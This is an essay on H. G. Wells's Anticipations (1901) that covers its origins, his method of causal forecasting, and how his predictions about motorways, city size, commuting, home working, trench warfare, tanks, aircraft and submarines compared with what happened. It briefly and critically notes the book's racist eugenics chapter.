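# H. G. Wells's Anticipations (1901): its forecasts, its record and its eugenics

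## How Wells came to write the book, and how he forecast

In *Anticipations* (1901), the English novelist H. G. Wells tried to forecast the twentieth century, beginning with motor vehicles and roads and ending with a world state under a trained elite, the New Republic. The book sold very well and made him a public thinker as well as a storyteller. Its last chapter, which has done lasting harm to his reputation, contains a racist programme of eugenics, the attempt to change a population's heredity by controlling who has children.

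Wells was 34 when he wrote *Anticipations*. His father was a professional cricketer who kept a small shop in Bromley, and the family had little money. According to *Mr. Wells on Himself*, The Spectator's 1934 review of his autobiography, Wells started work as a shop assistant, turned to teaching, won scholarships, studied science at South Kensington in London and became a tutor at a correspondence college. He then made his name with what he called "scientific romances", including *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*. By 1902 he had been writing them for eight years, according to *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow* by the science-fiction writer James Gunn.

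Wells's literary agent, James B. Pinker, suggested the articles and persuaded him that literary men who thought about such things had a duty to state their views. The *Fortnightly Review*, a London magazine edited by W. L. Courtney, ran the series from April to December 1901 with the subtitle "An Experiment in Prophecy". The *North American Review* ran it in the United States from June to November. Chapman & Hall published the British book in November and Harper & Brothers the American one. Wells had noticed the date 1902 on the title page and, in a letter of 4 November, pressed Pinker for publication that month: "it seems the moment is now." Linda Dryden prints the letter in *H. G. Wells and J. B. Pinker*. The book was in its fourth edition by 27 December and went through eight in its first year. Chapman & Hall reissued it in 1914, and in 1934 Wells still called it "the keystone to the main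 arch of my work".

Wells presented his conclusions as the end of a line of reasoning, but there is good evidence that he wanted to reach them. In a letter to his friend Elizabeth Healy, he said the book's purpose was to destroy monarchy, monogamy, the British Empire, respectability and belief in God, disguised as "a speculation about motor cars & electric heating". This was a joke between friends, but he told Pinker something similar on business. Dryden shows that he wanted Pinker to assure literary people that motor cars disappeared after the first chapter and that the last chapter and most of the middle were about religion and morals. That was an exaggeration, since his chapter on war has heavy guns travelling by motor road. He also opened the final instalment by telling readers that he had written the earlier ones mainly to show that the New Republic was attainable.

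### Why he gave up fiction

Earlier writers had mostly put their pictures of the future into stories, as Wells had himself. In a footnote to the first chapter of *Anticipations*, Wells (1902) explained why he had now chosen nonfiction. He wrote that fiction is concrete and definite and "permits of no open alternatives". A novelist has to show the reader one London of the year 2000, without saying how else it might look, and spoils the illusion if he stops to argue for it. Wells also objected that nobody holds a storyteller to his prophecies, and that most fiction about the future was really satire or warning about the present. He thought forecasting should follow the scientific method.

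The same footnote contains his list of serious forecasts, which he thought almost complete. It has some suggestions by the philosopher Herbert Spencer, Benjamin Kidd's *Social Evolution*, hints from the medical writer Archdall Reid, a few political forecasts, mostly German, remarks by the aviation pioneer Samuel Langley in an 1884 magazine, the chemist William Crookes's warning about the wheat supply, and estimates of how long the coal would last. He contrasted these with more than a hundred works of fiction about the future, a count he got from a bibliographer.

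### From roads to morals

Wells arranged the book so that each forecast prepares the next. The steps run as follows.

1. *Transport to cities.* People will spend about an hour travelling each way to work, so the speed of travel limits how far a city can spread. Faster transport would loosen the compact city into what he called an "urban region", a wide and thinly settled area of houses, gardens and small towns.
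2. *Cities to classes.* In the urban region different sorts of people would settle apart, while machinery broke up the old division between gentry and labourers. Wells expected four groups in its place: shareholders, who own without managing; the People of the Abyss, whom mechanical progress leaves without property or work; a mass of agents, financiers and political organisers; and the engineers, doctors, teachers and other trained people, here called the capable class.
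3. *Classes to politics.* So mixed a population shares no detailed opinions. Party organisers can hold their voters together only by patriotism, and patriotism needs a foreigner to oppose.
4. *Politics to war.* Each government provokes its neighbours to stay in office. The politicians drift towards a war that none of them wants, because the one who turns back loses power.
5. *War to world state.* Elected politicians run the war badly. The capable class discovers that it already has the roads, the food, the water, the electricity and the guns in its hands, and it takes over, by revolution or by degrees. A single state eventually replaces the nations.
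6. *World state to morals.* Having decided who would rule, Wells deduced what such people would believe and how they would treat everybody else.

The second link is looser than the others. Wells described the new classes as "less intimately related to transit" and traced them to machinery in general. He also started afresh in the chapter on war, reasoning from the improved rifle to the kind of state that would fight well with it. So even if he was wrong about roads, some of his later forecasts could still hold. Much more depends on the fifth link, which requires technical skill to turn into political power and the experts of hostile countries to see one another as kin and stop fighting. Wells imagined a speech in which they decide to do so, but he gave little reason to expect engineers to feel less patriotic than their neighbours.

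### Why transport came first

Wells began his chain of forecasts with transport because it affected so much else, yet its own development seemed to him "comparatively independent" of the things it changed. Among its effects he named the growth of the great cities, the rapid peopling of America and China's entry into European politics. Transport itself, he thought, advanced because inventors tried out their ideas and buyers adopted what was profitable. If Germany overthrew the British Empire, or Western Europe returned to the Roman church, he expected that the door-handles and the mileage of line might change, but not the general course of locomotion. The work could continue even without Europe, since people in Japan, Australasia and America could carry it on. For similar reasons he kept frontiers and foreigners out of the early chapters. He wanted to settle what would happen everywhere before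 asking how nations would differ.

His own forecast is slightly at odds with this claim. He expected bus companies to win the right to build private motor roads, perhaps only "after tough legislative struggles", so the roads would depend a good deal on politics, even though the invention of the motor may not have.

### The pumping engine and the horse cart

Wells's reasoning is clearest in his history of the railway, which takes up much of the first chapter. He asked why the steam locomotive appeared around 1800 and no earlier, and argued that ordinary engineers had until then lacked a simple, profitable machine on which to learn to handle steam. A new need could not explain the timing, because Roman and Chinese administrators had badly needed fast transport, and neither could new knowledge, because people had used steam in toys and pumps for two thousand years.

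English geology supplied one. The coal lay in low basins over clay, so the mines flooded. Wind was too unreliable to drive the pumps, so mine owners turned to steam. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen, James Watt and many others improved the pumping engine for a century, until it only had to be put on wheels to make a locomotive. Richard Trevithick had one running by 1804.

Pumping engines had not needed to be light, however, and the locomotive that developed from them was too heavy for the roads of the time. Its builders put it on the rails of tramways, where horses already pulled heavy goods. Those tracks were as wide as an ordinary cart, whose width had been set by the strength of one horse, so the railways inherited a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Wells blamed this gauge for cramped carriages and for a practical limit of about fifty miles an hour. "Before every engine, as it were, trots the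 ghost of a superseded horse," he wrote. He added that if the biggest horses had been Shetland ponies, passengers would be travelling at twenty miles an hour.

Wells reasoned that if accidents of history had produced the railway's limits, a vehicle with different origins could escape them. The railway companies had too much capital invested in the existing design to change it without competition. He forecast that this competition would come from motor vehicles on their own wide roads, which a count of railway passengers in 1901 would not have suggested.

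He did overestimate how much a gauge inherited from horse-drawn vehicles limited trains. A reader, Rudolf Cyrian, pointed out to him that several American expresses averaged more than sixty miles an hour on the same gauge, with wider and taller carriages and a table steady enough to write on. Cyrian explained that the problem in England was how little height and width the railways allowed for rolling stock. Wells thanked him and printed the letter as a footnote, but left the argument in the text unchanged. High-speed trains now run at over 180 miles an hour on the same gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches.

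### Trends and causes

Wells contrasted this method with trend extension, which means continuing a past rate of change and which he admitted having used himself. If London had grown sevenfold in a hundred years, it would grow forty-ninefold in two hundred, and the forecaster would imagine gigantic tenements to hold the people, with moving pavements between them. He now preferred "an analysis of operating causes", or causal forecasting, which asks what drives a change and what limits it. Railways had drawn trade into the cities while most workers still had to live within walking distance, so the centres had filled up. That trend would last only until cheap transport carried the workers too, when the same inventions would push people outwards.

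In a long footnote on newspapers he applied the distinction again, with a worse result. Evening papers were advertising more and more editions, and some people expected hourly papers to follow. Wells dismissed this as "an expansion of the obvious". Hourly papers would need readers who wanted hourly news, he argued, and "no human being wants that". People were impatient only for share prices, betting, lottery lists and examination results. He expected an agency to send those by wire to a recording machine in the home, "beside the barometer", and the printed paper to settle at one edition a day.

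Wells was right that urgent news would move from the printed paper to an electrical device in the home. But he badly underestimated the appetite for it, as round-the-clock news channels and phone alerts have shown, and people who simply extended the trend came closer. It was sensible to ask about demand, but a causal forecast is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of the causes, and Wells was guessing at other people's tastes. A few lines later, when describing the daily paper of the future, he openly relied on his own, which he supposed were close to those of "a respectable mechanic of the year 2000".

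Each link Wells adds to his argument makes the whole sequence less likely to hold. He put no probabilities on his six links, so the figures here are only illustrative. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the one before it held, the chance that all six hold is about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent a link, it is about 53 per cent. A world state might come about in another way, so its own chances could be higher than those of the whole sequence. Even so, a careful forecaster would grow less confident as the chain lengthened, whereas Wells grew more confident. He called the book "very hypothetical" on its first page, but by the end of the fifth chapter he was forecasting that democracy would "inevitably" pass away.

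### "The Discovery of the Future"

On 24 January 1902 Wells defended forecasting in a lecture at the Royal Institution, a London scientific body known for its public talks. Dryden records that a few weeks earlier Wells had promised the astronomer Richard Gregory that he would "talk treason" there. Gregory published the text in the journal *Nature* that February.

In *The Discovery of the Future*, Wells (1913) began by distinguishing two types of mind. The "legal" type judges present things by precedent and rules laid down in the past, while the "creative" type judges them by what they will lead to. If keeping a solemn promise would cause suffering, a legal-minded person would keep it, a creative-minded person would break it, and most people, who have both habits, would hesitate. Without giving evidence, Wells also described the creative type as more common in western nations and called the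 legal type "oriental". He thought the legal habit prevails because people believe they can know the past but not the future.

Wells replied with an analogy to geology. Shakespeare's contemporaries knew only the past that memory and records preserved. Later, investigators began to ask "Why?" about odd-shaped stones and the bands in quarry walls, which had always been there to see, and worked out a history of the earth that no one had witnessed. Wells called this the "inductive past" and proposed a matching inductive future, which people would work out by studying causes now operating instead of fossils.

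The comparison is imperfect because a fossil is a trace of the past, and the future has left no traces. Wells half admitted this when he said that a man of science has some material about the year 1600 and practically none about the year 4000. But he could answer that the established sciences forecast all the time. Astronomers predict the movements of the stars, and chemists had described elements before anyone found them. It was an open question whether human beings are too unpredictable to forecast in the same way.

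Wells thought that large numbers of people would be easier to forecast than individuals, just as nobody can say where one grain will land when a cart tips out a load of sand, but anyone can describe the heap. This is statistically sound if the individuals act independently. The random scatter in an average then shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so an average over a million people has a thousandth of the scatter of a single person. When people copy each other, their differences don't cancel out in this way. Wells acknowledged that thoughts are contagious and that a Napoleon can seem to take possession of the entire heap. He conceded that if such men really do change history, a forecaster can say only what will follow if people do this or that.

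But he did not believe that they do. He said that if Caesar, Napoleon and William the Conqueror had been exchanged at birth, nothing serious would have changed. He offered this as a confession of belief and hardly argued for it. He then retreated to the safer claim that whatever a great man does against the larger forces will perish in the end. That is very difficult to test, since one can always wait longer. He also conceded that nobody can estimate "accidents and accelerations and delays". If so, his method might give the direction of a change but would be a poor guide to its date, and *Anticipations* contains many dates.

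Wells soon pushed back one of these forecasts. In the last instalment he had supposed that the New Republic would be "pretty freely controlling the general affairs of humanity" before the century ended. In the lecture he gave humanity "a couple of hundred years", or perhaps a thousand, to organise itself as a world state. He also admitted that a collision in space or a new disease might wipe out humanity first, and that he ruled out such things by faith alone.

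He was more certain about the nearer future. He said that crowded populations would spread out, and that within two or three decades the mass of white people would have to become better educated and more efficient. The Spectator (1902), reporting the lecture eight days later, called it striking but found it curious that his forecast of this rise in efficiency left out the possible results of China modernising as Japan had, which it called the "Japanning" of China.

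## Roads, cities and homes: the forecasts and the outcomes

Wells told the Royal Institution that crowded populations would spread out, but his forecast relied on vehicles that still barely worked. He admitted in *Anticipations* that most motors of the day were clumsy and left a "trail of stench". Because so many people were working on them, he assumed that a light, quiet engine would be developed and asked what would follow from it.

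### Motor roads

Wells expected three sorts of vehicle. Motor trucks would carry goods for large companies, which would also store and repair the public's vehicles. Private or hired cars would cover three hundred miles or more in a day, and their passengers could sleep on board or stop to pick flowers. Motor buses would compete with the suburban railways. All three were common by the 1920s, and three hundred miles is now an easy day's drive.

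Wells thought motor buses would lose so much time behind horses that their owners would build roads for motors alone. These would be very wide, probably surfaced with good asphalt and sloped to drain. Traffic in opposite directions would keep strictly apart, and where roads branched, one stream would cross the other by a bridge. This is a good description of a motorway, which nobody had built by 1901.

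His dates were much too early. He imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading in a magazine that America, Germany and other countries already had thousands of miles of such roads. The closest match in 1910 was the Long Island Motor Parkway, a private toll road that opened in 1908 with bridges over the crossroads but nothing to divide the two directions. Berlin's AVUS, a few miles of divided road that was also a racing circuit, followed in 1921. Italy opened its first motorway, from Milan towards the lakes, in 1924. Germany's road from Cologne to Bonn opened in 1932, the Pennsylvania Turnpike in the United States in 1940 and Britain's Preston By-pass in 1958. Wells was right that England would lag, and London to Brighton, his example of a profitable route, still has a motorway for only part of the way.

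Wells also misjudged who would build the roads for fast traffic. Private companies built some of the first, but governments built most of the later ones, mainly for cars and trucks. His forecast of separate roads was still right because fast traffic needed them, whoever paid.

In a footnote, Wells imagined replacing petrol with a portable substance that electricity from wind or water power could decompose and that would later return the energy as a current. This is close to how a hydrogen fuel cell works, and a rechargeable battery does much the same job.

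### Railways, moving platforms and ships

Wells expected the railways to keep the coal and timber, which no road vehicle could carry as cheaply, along with cheap excursions and perhaps luxurious long-distance trains. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising a review of his forecasts by the retired federal analyst Paul Crabtree in 2007, credits him with foreseeing that only heavy freight would move by rail. That makes him sound both bolder and more mistaken than he was, since he expected trains to keep some passengers and they still carry a great many. He also thought almost all the existing lines would probably still be busy in a hundred years, but Britain has closed about half of its route mileage.

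Wells proposed moving platforms for city centres, which the Paris Exhibition of 1900 had demonstrated on a small scale. He imagined seven side by side in the tunnel of London's Inner Circle railway, six of them three feet wide and the fastest six feet wide, which together would just fill the tunnel's 24-foot width. The first would run at 4 mph and each of the others 4 mph faster than the one before, so the last would reach 28 mph. It would have seats and bookstalls. He doubted that the Inner Circle would be converted, because it was entangled with other lines, but he told his readers they were missing something by not living thirty or forty years later.

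No city has built such a system. Ordinary moving walkways run at less than walking pace. The Paris Métro installed a faster one at Montparnasse in 2002, designed for about 7 mph, but slowed it after passengers fell and later removed it. Wells considered only the time passengers lose to waiting and stopping. He didn't consider the cost of keeping a whole line moving when it was nearly empty, or how old people and people with heavy loads would manage seven steps between moving floors.

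His forecast for ships failed for a different reason. He extended a trend without asking what limited it, a mistake he had himself warned against. The experimental turbine ship *Turbinia* had reached 34½ knots, about 40 mph, and a naval destroyer 41 mph, so he saw "little doubt" that ships would reach 50 and even 60 mph "within the next few years". The French destroyer *Le Terrible* passed 50 mph on her trials in 1935, but the liner *United States*, which took the Atlantic record in 1952, averaged only about 41 mph. The power a ship needs rises at least as fast as the cube of its speed, so going from 41 to 60 mph in the same hull takes more than three times the power.

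### How an hour's journey sets the size of a city

Wells had made the same mistake about London, but this time he noticed it. He had pictured the city growing ever denser, and he called that picture the answer to a "rule-of-three sum", after the schoolroom method of finding a missing number by proportion. His sum had left out the daily journey to work. He set the limit for that journey at an hour each way, "without a close and uncongenial scrutiny of statistics". With that limit, a city's greatest radius in miles equals the speed of its ordinary transport in miles per hour, and its area is π times the square of that radius.

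| Transport | Radius in miles | Area in square miles | People per square mile in a city of four million |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 | 50 | 80,000 |
| Horse | 8 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Suburban service at 30 mph | 30 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Travel at 100 mph | 100 | 31,400 | 130 |

The area people can reach within a given time grows with the square of their speed, so replacing walking with a 30 mph service gives a city 56 times as much room. But that larger area could still fill up at the old density, so faster travel alone is not enough to predict a lower one.

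Wells said that a city lives on the trade of the region it commands, and this trade can support only a certain number of people. He therefore expected growth to stop long before the new space was full. Even forty million people within a hundred-mile radius would average about 1,270 per square mile, only slightly above England's density today.

Wells thought that people who could afford to choose would want to move out of the city for the countryside, a garden, healthier air for their children and a house of their own. Shops, schools and doctors kept them there. He expected better deliveries to make living near shops less important, and he thought people would gather around smaller towns to be near schools and doctors. He expected the centre to keep one attraction, which he called "the love of the crowd".

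London's history fits this well at first. The County of London, roughly today's inner boroughs, had about 4.5 million people in 1901. By the early 1980s, Inner London's population had fallen to about 2.5 million, while the suburbs and the towns beyond them had grown enormously. Inner London has since recovered to about 3.4 million, so the pull of the centre was stronger than Wells's transport argument alone would suggest.

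### Later measurements of travel time

Wells guessed his limit of an hour each way, but researchers have since measured something similar. In the 1970s Yacov Zahavi, working at the World Bank, found that people in very different places spend about the same time travelling. In *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994), the physicist Cesare Marchetti put the average at about an hour a day and attributed it to instinct. That is half of Wells's daily total, but it is an average for all travel rather than a maximum for commuting.

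Walking at 5 kilometres an hour for half an hour each way gives a city a radius of 2.5 kilometres, and Marchetti found no large ancient city whose walls reached further than that. Wells's walking city has more than six times the area of a city that size. But Marchetti's history of Berlin supports the principle that a city's size depends on the speed of travel. Berlin's radius was 2.5 kilometres in 1800 and grew in proportion to the speed of horse trams, electric trams, the underground and cars, until it reached about 20 kilometres.

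Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues compared surveys from 43 countries, with a combined population of 4.4 billion, in *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption* (2025). They found that people spend an average of 1.27 hours a day travelling, including the working hours of drivers and others who travel for pay. National averages ranged from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea and had no significant relation to income. So people in rich countries, with their cars and fast trains, have used the extra speed to go further, as Wells expected. The researchers don't think the figure is a constant, and suggest that tiredness and frustration limit long journeys, while a wish to get out of the house keeps people from giving up travel.

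Other researchers reject the idea of a fixed travel time. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of the field, reports that the total delay from congestion in American cities grows roughly as the population to the power 1.3. The delay per person therefore grows roughly as the power 0.3, so doubling a city's population increases each person's delay by about 23 per cent. *Wandering in cities* (2015) concludes that commuting time rises with city size and that earlier studies missed this by averaging over large regions. These findings point to a weakness in Wells's formula, which treated speed as a property of the vehicle. On a crowded road, speed also depends on how many other people are using it, and cars will slow down in a city that spreads out around them.

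This may not contradict his one-hour limit, since he never claimed that everyone travels for the same time. The evidence from commuting is mixed. *Human Mobility* reports that commuting times stayed fairly stable around Washington between 1968 and 1994 but rose markedly in Minneapolis and St Paul during the 1990s. *Exploring universal patterns in human home-work commuting from mobile phone data* (2013) compared Portugal, Ivory Coast, Saudi Arabia and Boston, and found that typical commuting times hardly depended on distance within each place but differed between places.

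### How large the cities became

Wells thought it "fairly safe" that London, Berlin and St Petersburg would grow to well over twenty million people. He expected that New York, Philadelphia and Chicago would probably reach forty million, and that Hankow, now part of Wuhan in central China, almost certainly would. He was discussing their eventual limits and set no date, so the forecasts could in theory still come true.

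The cities are still far smaller than Wells forecast. London has 10.4 million people and New York 13.9 million, according to *The World's Largest Cities (Are No Longer the Ones You Think)*, a digest of the latest figures by UNRIC, the United Nations' regional information office. The other five are not on its list of cities above ten million. According to LuminoCity3D's online map *World City Populations 1975*, Wuhan is likely to shrink by 2050. Wells's forecast there started from his belief that the three towns around Hankow already held over five million people, far more than historians now estimate.

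These comparisons depend heavily on where a city's boundaries are drawn. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) defines a city as a continuous area with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre and at least 50,000 people in all. By that definition Jakarta has 42 million people, while an earlier projection for the same year, using Indonesia's own boundaries, gave it 12 million. The definition is particularly unsuitable for testing Wells's forecast, because his city of forty million would average about 490 people per square kilometre, so most of it might not count as a city.

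Wells's city forecasts are closer to the outcomes if the boundaries are drawn more widely. The 2020 census counted about 20.1 million people in the New York metropolitan area, 9.6 million in Chicago's and 6.2 million in Philadelphia's. In England, London, the South East and the East together had about 24 million in 2021, on roughly half the area of a circle with a hundred-mile radius. His forecast of well over twenty million for London has come true if that whole area counts as London, though it includes Norwich and Southampton, where most people have no daily connection with the capital. No reasonable boundary would make his figures for Berlin, St Petersburg or Chicago correct.

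Much of the explanation for Berlin and St Petersburg is political, and Wells had left politics out of these chapters. St Petersburg lost its place as capital and was besieged for almost 900 days, and Berlin was bombed, occupied and divided.

He also expected the great cities of the East to thin out. United Nations figures don't support this as a worldwide forecast. Nine of the ten largest cities are now in Asia, and the tenth is Cairo. About half of the world's cities are denser than they were in 2000, including 74 per cent of those in sub-Saharan Africa. The share of people living in places dense enough to count as cities has risen from a fifth in 1950 to 45 per cent now. Wells said that "town" and "city" would become terms as obsolete as "mail coach", but they have not.

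### The available area and the megalopolis

Wells called his circles the "available area", meaning where people could live, and did not expect buildings to cover them. He wrote that the Londoner of 2000 might have a choice of nearly all the country south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. By his own test of an hour's journey, this was too generous. Fast trains reach Peterborough and Swindon, both more than seventy miles out, in about an hour, but they take over an hour and a half to reach Nottingham and about two hours to reach Exeter. Away from the fast lines, an hour's journey covers much less distance. Marchetti put the average speed of a car in a large city at about 40 kilometres an hour (25 mph), which is nearer to Wells's cautious case than to his figure of a hundred.

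He made a similar claim for America, predicting that the whole stretch from Washington to Albany would be available to citizens of New York and Philadelphia before 2000. In 1961 the French geographer Jean Gottmann named the chain of cities from Boston to Washington "megalopolis", and The Wilson Quarterly's summary credits Wells with foreseeing it. He deserves part of the credit, because he saw that New York, Philadelphia and Washington would belong to one region, with woods and farms between the towns, but he extended it up the Hudson to Albany and left out Boston. He also expected people to have access to the whole region, and the train from New York to Washington still takes about three hours. Marchetti described this corridor as a single unit for managers, politicians and senior professionals, who fly between its cities when they need to. For most people it remains several separate places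 to live and work.

In Britain, Wells expected everything south of the Highlands to become one urban region, with houses scattered among parks, orchards and golf links. Parts of the Home Counties look like this, but elsewhere the law has prevented it. Building has required planning permission since 1947, and green belts, where new building is tightly restricted, now cover about an eighth of England. Wells considered why people would want to move to the country but overlooked how hard residents there would fight to keep others out.

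### Telephones and the electric house

The telephone strengthened Wells's case that cities would spread out. A household could order goods from any London shop, examine them at home and send them back, all within a day. Within fifty years, he thought, the post office would deliver parcels up to a hundred miles in a few hours for about a penny a pound. Home shopping eventually became normal, mostly through the internet. Wells also expected cheap delivery to break the power of the big general stores, which he called "Messrs. Omnium", and bring back specialist shops, but Amazon has shown that a general store can gain even more from it.

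He also thought a businessman could stay at home in his library and "bargain, discuss, promise, hint, threaten" by telephone. He wrote that only habit and minor considerations kept many firms' offices in London. But Marchetti noted in 1994 that in France messages and travel had grown together for well over a century, and he saw no sign that one was replacing the other. Large-scale home working came only with video calls and the pandemic of 2020. In autumn 2024 the Office for National Statistics found that 28 per cent of working adults in Great Britain divided their time between home and a workplace. Graduates were far more likely to do so than people without qualifications, which fits Wells's forecast, since he limited it to the prosperous classes.

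Wells expected the engineer or doctor of the future to have no servants, because few would be available and a better house would need none. It would have heating in the walls, filtered air, a bathroom for every bedroom and an electric cooker with exact temperature control. Dirty plates would soak clean in a solvent, and turning a tap would wash the windows. The wife would do the remaining housework. Live-in servants did become rare in Britain after the Second World War, and central heating, electric cookers and dishwashers took over much of their work.

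Wells wrongly expected many families to build their own homes. He argued that once buyers could choose from a much wider area, the developer of a "building estate" would lose the advantage of owning the convenient land, and each district would develop its own style. But developers could also build more cheaply by repeating one design, and cheap transport opened up large sites for them. Levitt & Sons built more than 17,000 nearly identical houses at Levittown on Long Island between 1947 and 1951. Companies that build in quantity still produce most new houses in Britain.

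Wells had recently watched bricklayers working on a private house and was appalled at how slow they were. He imagined a machine that would run along a rail and "squeeze out wall as one squeezes paint from a tube". Builders now have such machines, which print walls in layers of concrete, but use them for only a tiny share of new houses.

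## War, aircraft and the great powers: the forecasts and the outcomes

The chapter on war in *Anticipations* imagines a fight between two well-prepared neighbours. Wells worked out how they would fight from the range of the rifle, much as he had worked out the size of cities from the speed of travel. He expected enormous guns to travel back and forth on the new motor roads behind a front line that hardly moved.

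### Rifles and trenches

Wells thought the rifle would gain a telescopic sight, become reliable at a mile or more, and spray bullets like a machine gun when necessary. Smokeless powder already let a man shoot without showing where he was. Two hidden marksmen could therefore stop a large force in the open, and their enemies could reach them only by creeping forward at night or behind smoke, digging pits as they went. He supposed a few hundred such men could hold a very wide position, and a few thousand a whole frontier.

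The war would therefore open with "a vast duel all along the frontier". Machines would dig second, third and fourth lines of trenches. A commander far in the rear would direct the front by telephone, and observers in balloons would tell the gunners where to drop shells up to ten miles away. The whole nation would work for the war. Doctors, engineers and food dealers would do much the same jobs as in peacetime, but under state orders, because a government that had to haggle with railway companies would be at a great disadvantage. Wells also expected the law to give civilians less protection, since nearly all of them would be helping to fight.

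Wells owed much of this to Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier who had published six volumes on the future of war in 1898. Bloch argued that entrenched infantry were getting steadily better at defence, so a war between fairly equal opponents would end in deadlock. Wells recommended Bloch's work in *Anticipations* and complained that English readers could get only a summary. He disagreed with Bloch about details. Bloch expected a war between Russia and Austria to begin with masses of Russian cavalry, and Wells replied that a few riflemen on bicycles could ambush them. In a January 1916 article, which appears in The Saturday Evening Post's *H.G. Wells' Predictions of War*, Wells called Bloch the prophet who "emerges with the most honor from this war".

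Much of this happened in the First World War. By the end of 1914 two lines of trenches ran for about 440 miles from Switzerland to the North Sea, and for more than three years neither side could break through. Generals commanded by telephone from the rear, though shells often cut the wires once an attack began. The British government took control of the railways when war broke out, set up a Ministry of Munitions in 1915 and brought in conscription in 1916. Wells didn't foresee that women would do much of the work. In his account they leave the danger zone with the children, but by 1918 nearly a million women were working in British munitions.

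Wells was badly wrong about the soldiers. He expected thousands of sober, highly trained men to replace the hundreds of thousands, and said that armies would almost stop recruiting the poor. Instead, the countries at war mobilised more than 60 million men. Artillery also killed more of them than the rifle did. In British medical records, shells and mortar bombs caused about 58 per cent of wounds and bullets 39 per cent. Wells had written that his marksmen could hold out unless long-range guns searched their ground very ably, but he then suggested that good trenches and tunnels might defeat even the guns. Gunners with enough shells, however, can cover the whole area without finding each man, and an army under such fire needs constant replacements. Bloch was closer to the truth, because he expected armies of millions and a war that ended through hunger and exhaustion. The small, independent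 infantry groups that Wells forecast did appear in 1918, when German storm troops used them to get through the British lines, but they were part of a mass army.

Wells also took back part of the forecast that people now praise. Near the end of the chapter he wrote that real wars would "never be that theoretical deadlock we have sketched". One side would always be more efficient, would start the war because it knew it would win, and would strike without pause. But Germany and Austria-Hungary started fighting in 1914 and lost after four years.

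### Armoured vehicles

Wells was inconsistent about tanks. In the main text he wrote that "ironclad road fighting-machines may perhaps play a considerable part" in the final advance. In a footnote he said that his reason inclined him to expect "a sort of land ironclad", since armoured trains already existed, but that he could imagine only smashed wheels and "iron tortoises" overrun by hidden men. He admitted that he detested slow, defensive fighting, and he let that distaste overrule his reasoning.

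Two years later, Wells turned this reasoning into a story, *The Land Ironclads* (1903), which begins with a lieutenant and a war correspondent looking out over a stalemate. When the correspondent says that this is war, the lieutenant answers, "No, it's Bloch." Then the enemy's machines arrive. Each has a long steel frame on eight pairs of driving wheels, each about ten feet across, with riflemen in little cabins along the sides. The wheels are "pedrails", which have feet around the rim to cross rough ground. Bramah Diplock had invented pedrails in 1899; tanks run on caterpillar tracks instead (Interesting Literature, *A Summary and Analysis of 'The Land Ironclads' by H. G. Wells*, 2025).

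British tanks first went into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916. Charles R. Keller II writes that the story inspired Winston Churchill, who pushed the new weapon forward despite the army's reluctance. The designers drew more on tracked farm tractors than on the story. Wells's doubts in the footnote had some basis, because early tanks moved at walking pace and constantly broke down. More than 400 fought on the first day at Amiens in August 1918, but only six were fit for action four days later. Still, the infantry needed them most on the first day, to get across the trenches.

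### Aircraft

Wells predicted that a successful aeroplane would have flown and landed safely long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950". The Wright brothers did this in December 1903, two years after the book came out. The forecast was technically correct, but anyone who had expected to wait until about 1950 for aeroplanes would have been unprepared.

In a preface added after the First World War to his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), Wells called himself "rather a slow prophet" and said that the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years before *Anticipations* forecast it. He blamed a wish not to shock sceptical readers and "a less creditable disposition to hedge". He understated his error, because he had set his imaginary air battle in 1950 and Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, 39 years earlier.

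His forecast of what aircraft would do in war was much better. He expected observation balloons to be so useful to gunners that each side would build flying machines to destroy the other's balloons, and these machines would then fight each other. The winner would have "command of the air", and its army would be able to see while the enemy's was blind. It would drop explosives and firebombs on camps and supplies far behind the front, and people all over the losing country would keep looking up in fear. Fighter aircraft did develop partly to stop enemy observers, and bombing behind the front followed. Wells expected the loser's defences to collapse within weeks, but in the First World War the advantage in the air changed hands several times without settling the outcome. The fighting in Normandy in 1944 was closer to his picture, because Allied aircraft made it very dangerous for German columns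 to move by day.

Real aircraft were very different from the one Wells imagined, which had a row of gas-bags above a long car with wings. The crew would squeeze the bags at one end to tip the machine and make it glide downwards. He doubted that it could carry a gun of any size unless the gun fired backwards, so he expected its main weapon to be a steel ram. By 1915 fighters were firing machine guns forwards through their propellers, and pilots hardly ever rammed each other on purpose. Wells did give his crews parachutes, which British aeroplane pilots went without throughout the First World War.

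Wells gave flying only a footnote in his chapter on transport. He wrote that he believed in it but did not think it would ever be "a serious modification of transport and communication". People get sick and giddy in the air, he said, and must come down to earth to live. Both objections apply equally to ships, which were already carrying huge numbers of people across the oceans. Airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year, counting each flight separately, and have almost entirely replaced the ocean liner. The mistake had little effect on his forecasts about cities, since few people fly to work.

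### Submarines and commerce raiders

Wells expected warships to be fast and lightly armoured, with accurate guns and a ram. He was right about speed and gunnery, but navies spent the next decades building heavy battleships that fought from miles apart. He thought a war between two naval powers would last "a week or so", after which the loser's ships would be sunk, hunted down or shut up in port. Britain did keep most of the German surface fleet in port from 1914 to 1918, but the war at sea lasted as long as the war on land.

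Wells is now notorious for saying that his imagination refused to see a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He argued that the crew would breathe foul air at four times normal pressure, which would soon make good men second-rate. They would be almost blind, so they would have little chance of hitting anything with a torpedo. An enemy ship could ram them as they dived, and defeat would mean certain death.

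The first reason contains a mistake in physics. A submarine's hull withstands the water pressure, so the crew breathe air at close to normal pressure. The periscope reduced the blindness considerably. On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in about an hour and a half, killing about 1,450 men. Wells was right about the danger to the crews. In 1915 HMS *Dreadnought* sank a submarine by ramming it, and in the Second World War about 30,000 of Germany's 40,000 submariners died.

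He also dismissed commerce raiding, in which a weaker navy attacks merchant ships. He expected raiders to run short of coal, and the telegraph and wireless to reveal their position. This was a good forecast for surface ships. The German cruiser *Emden* took more than twenty merchant ships in the Indian Ocean in 1914, but an Australian cruiser destroyed her that November after a cable station in the Cocos Islands reported her.

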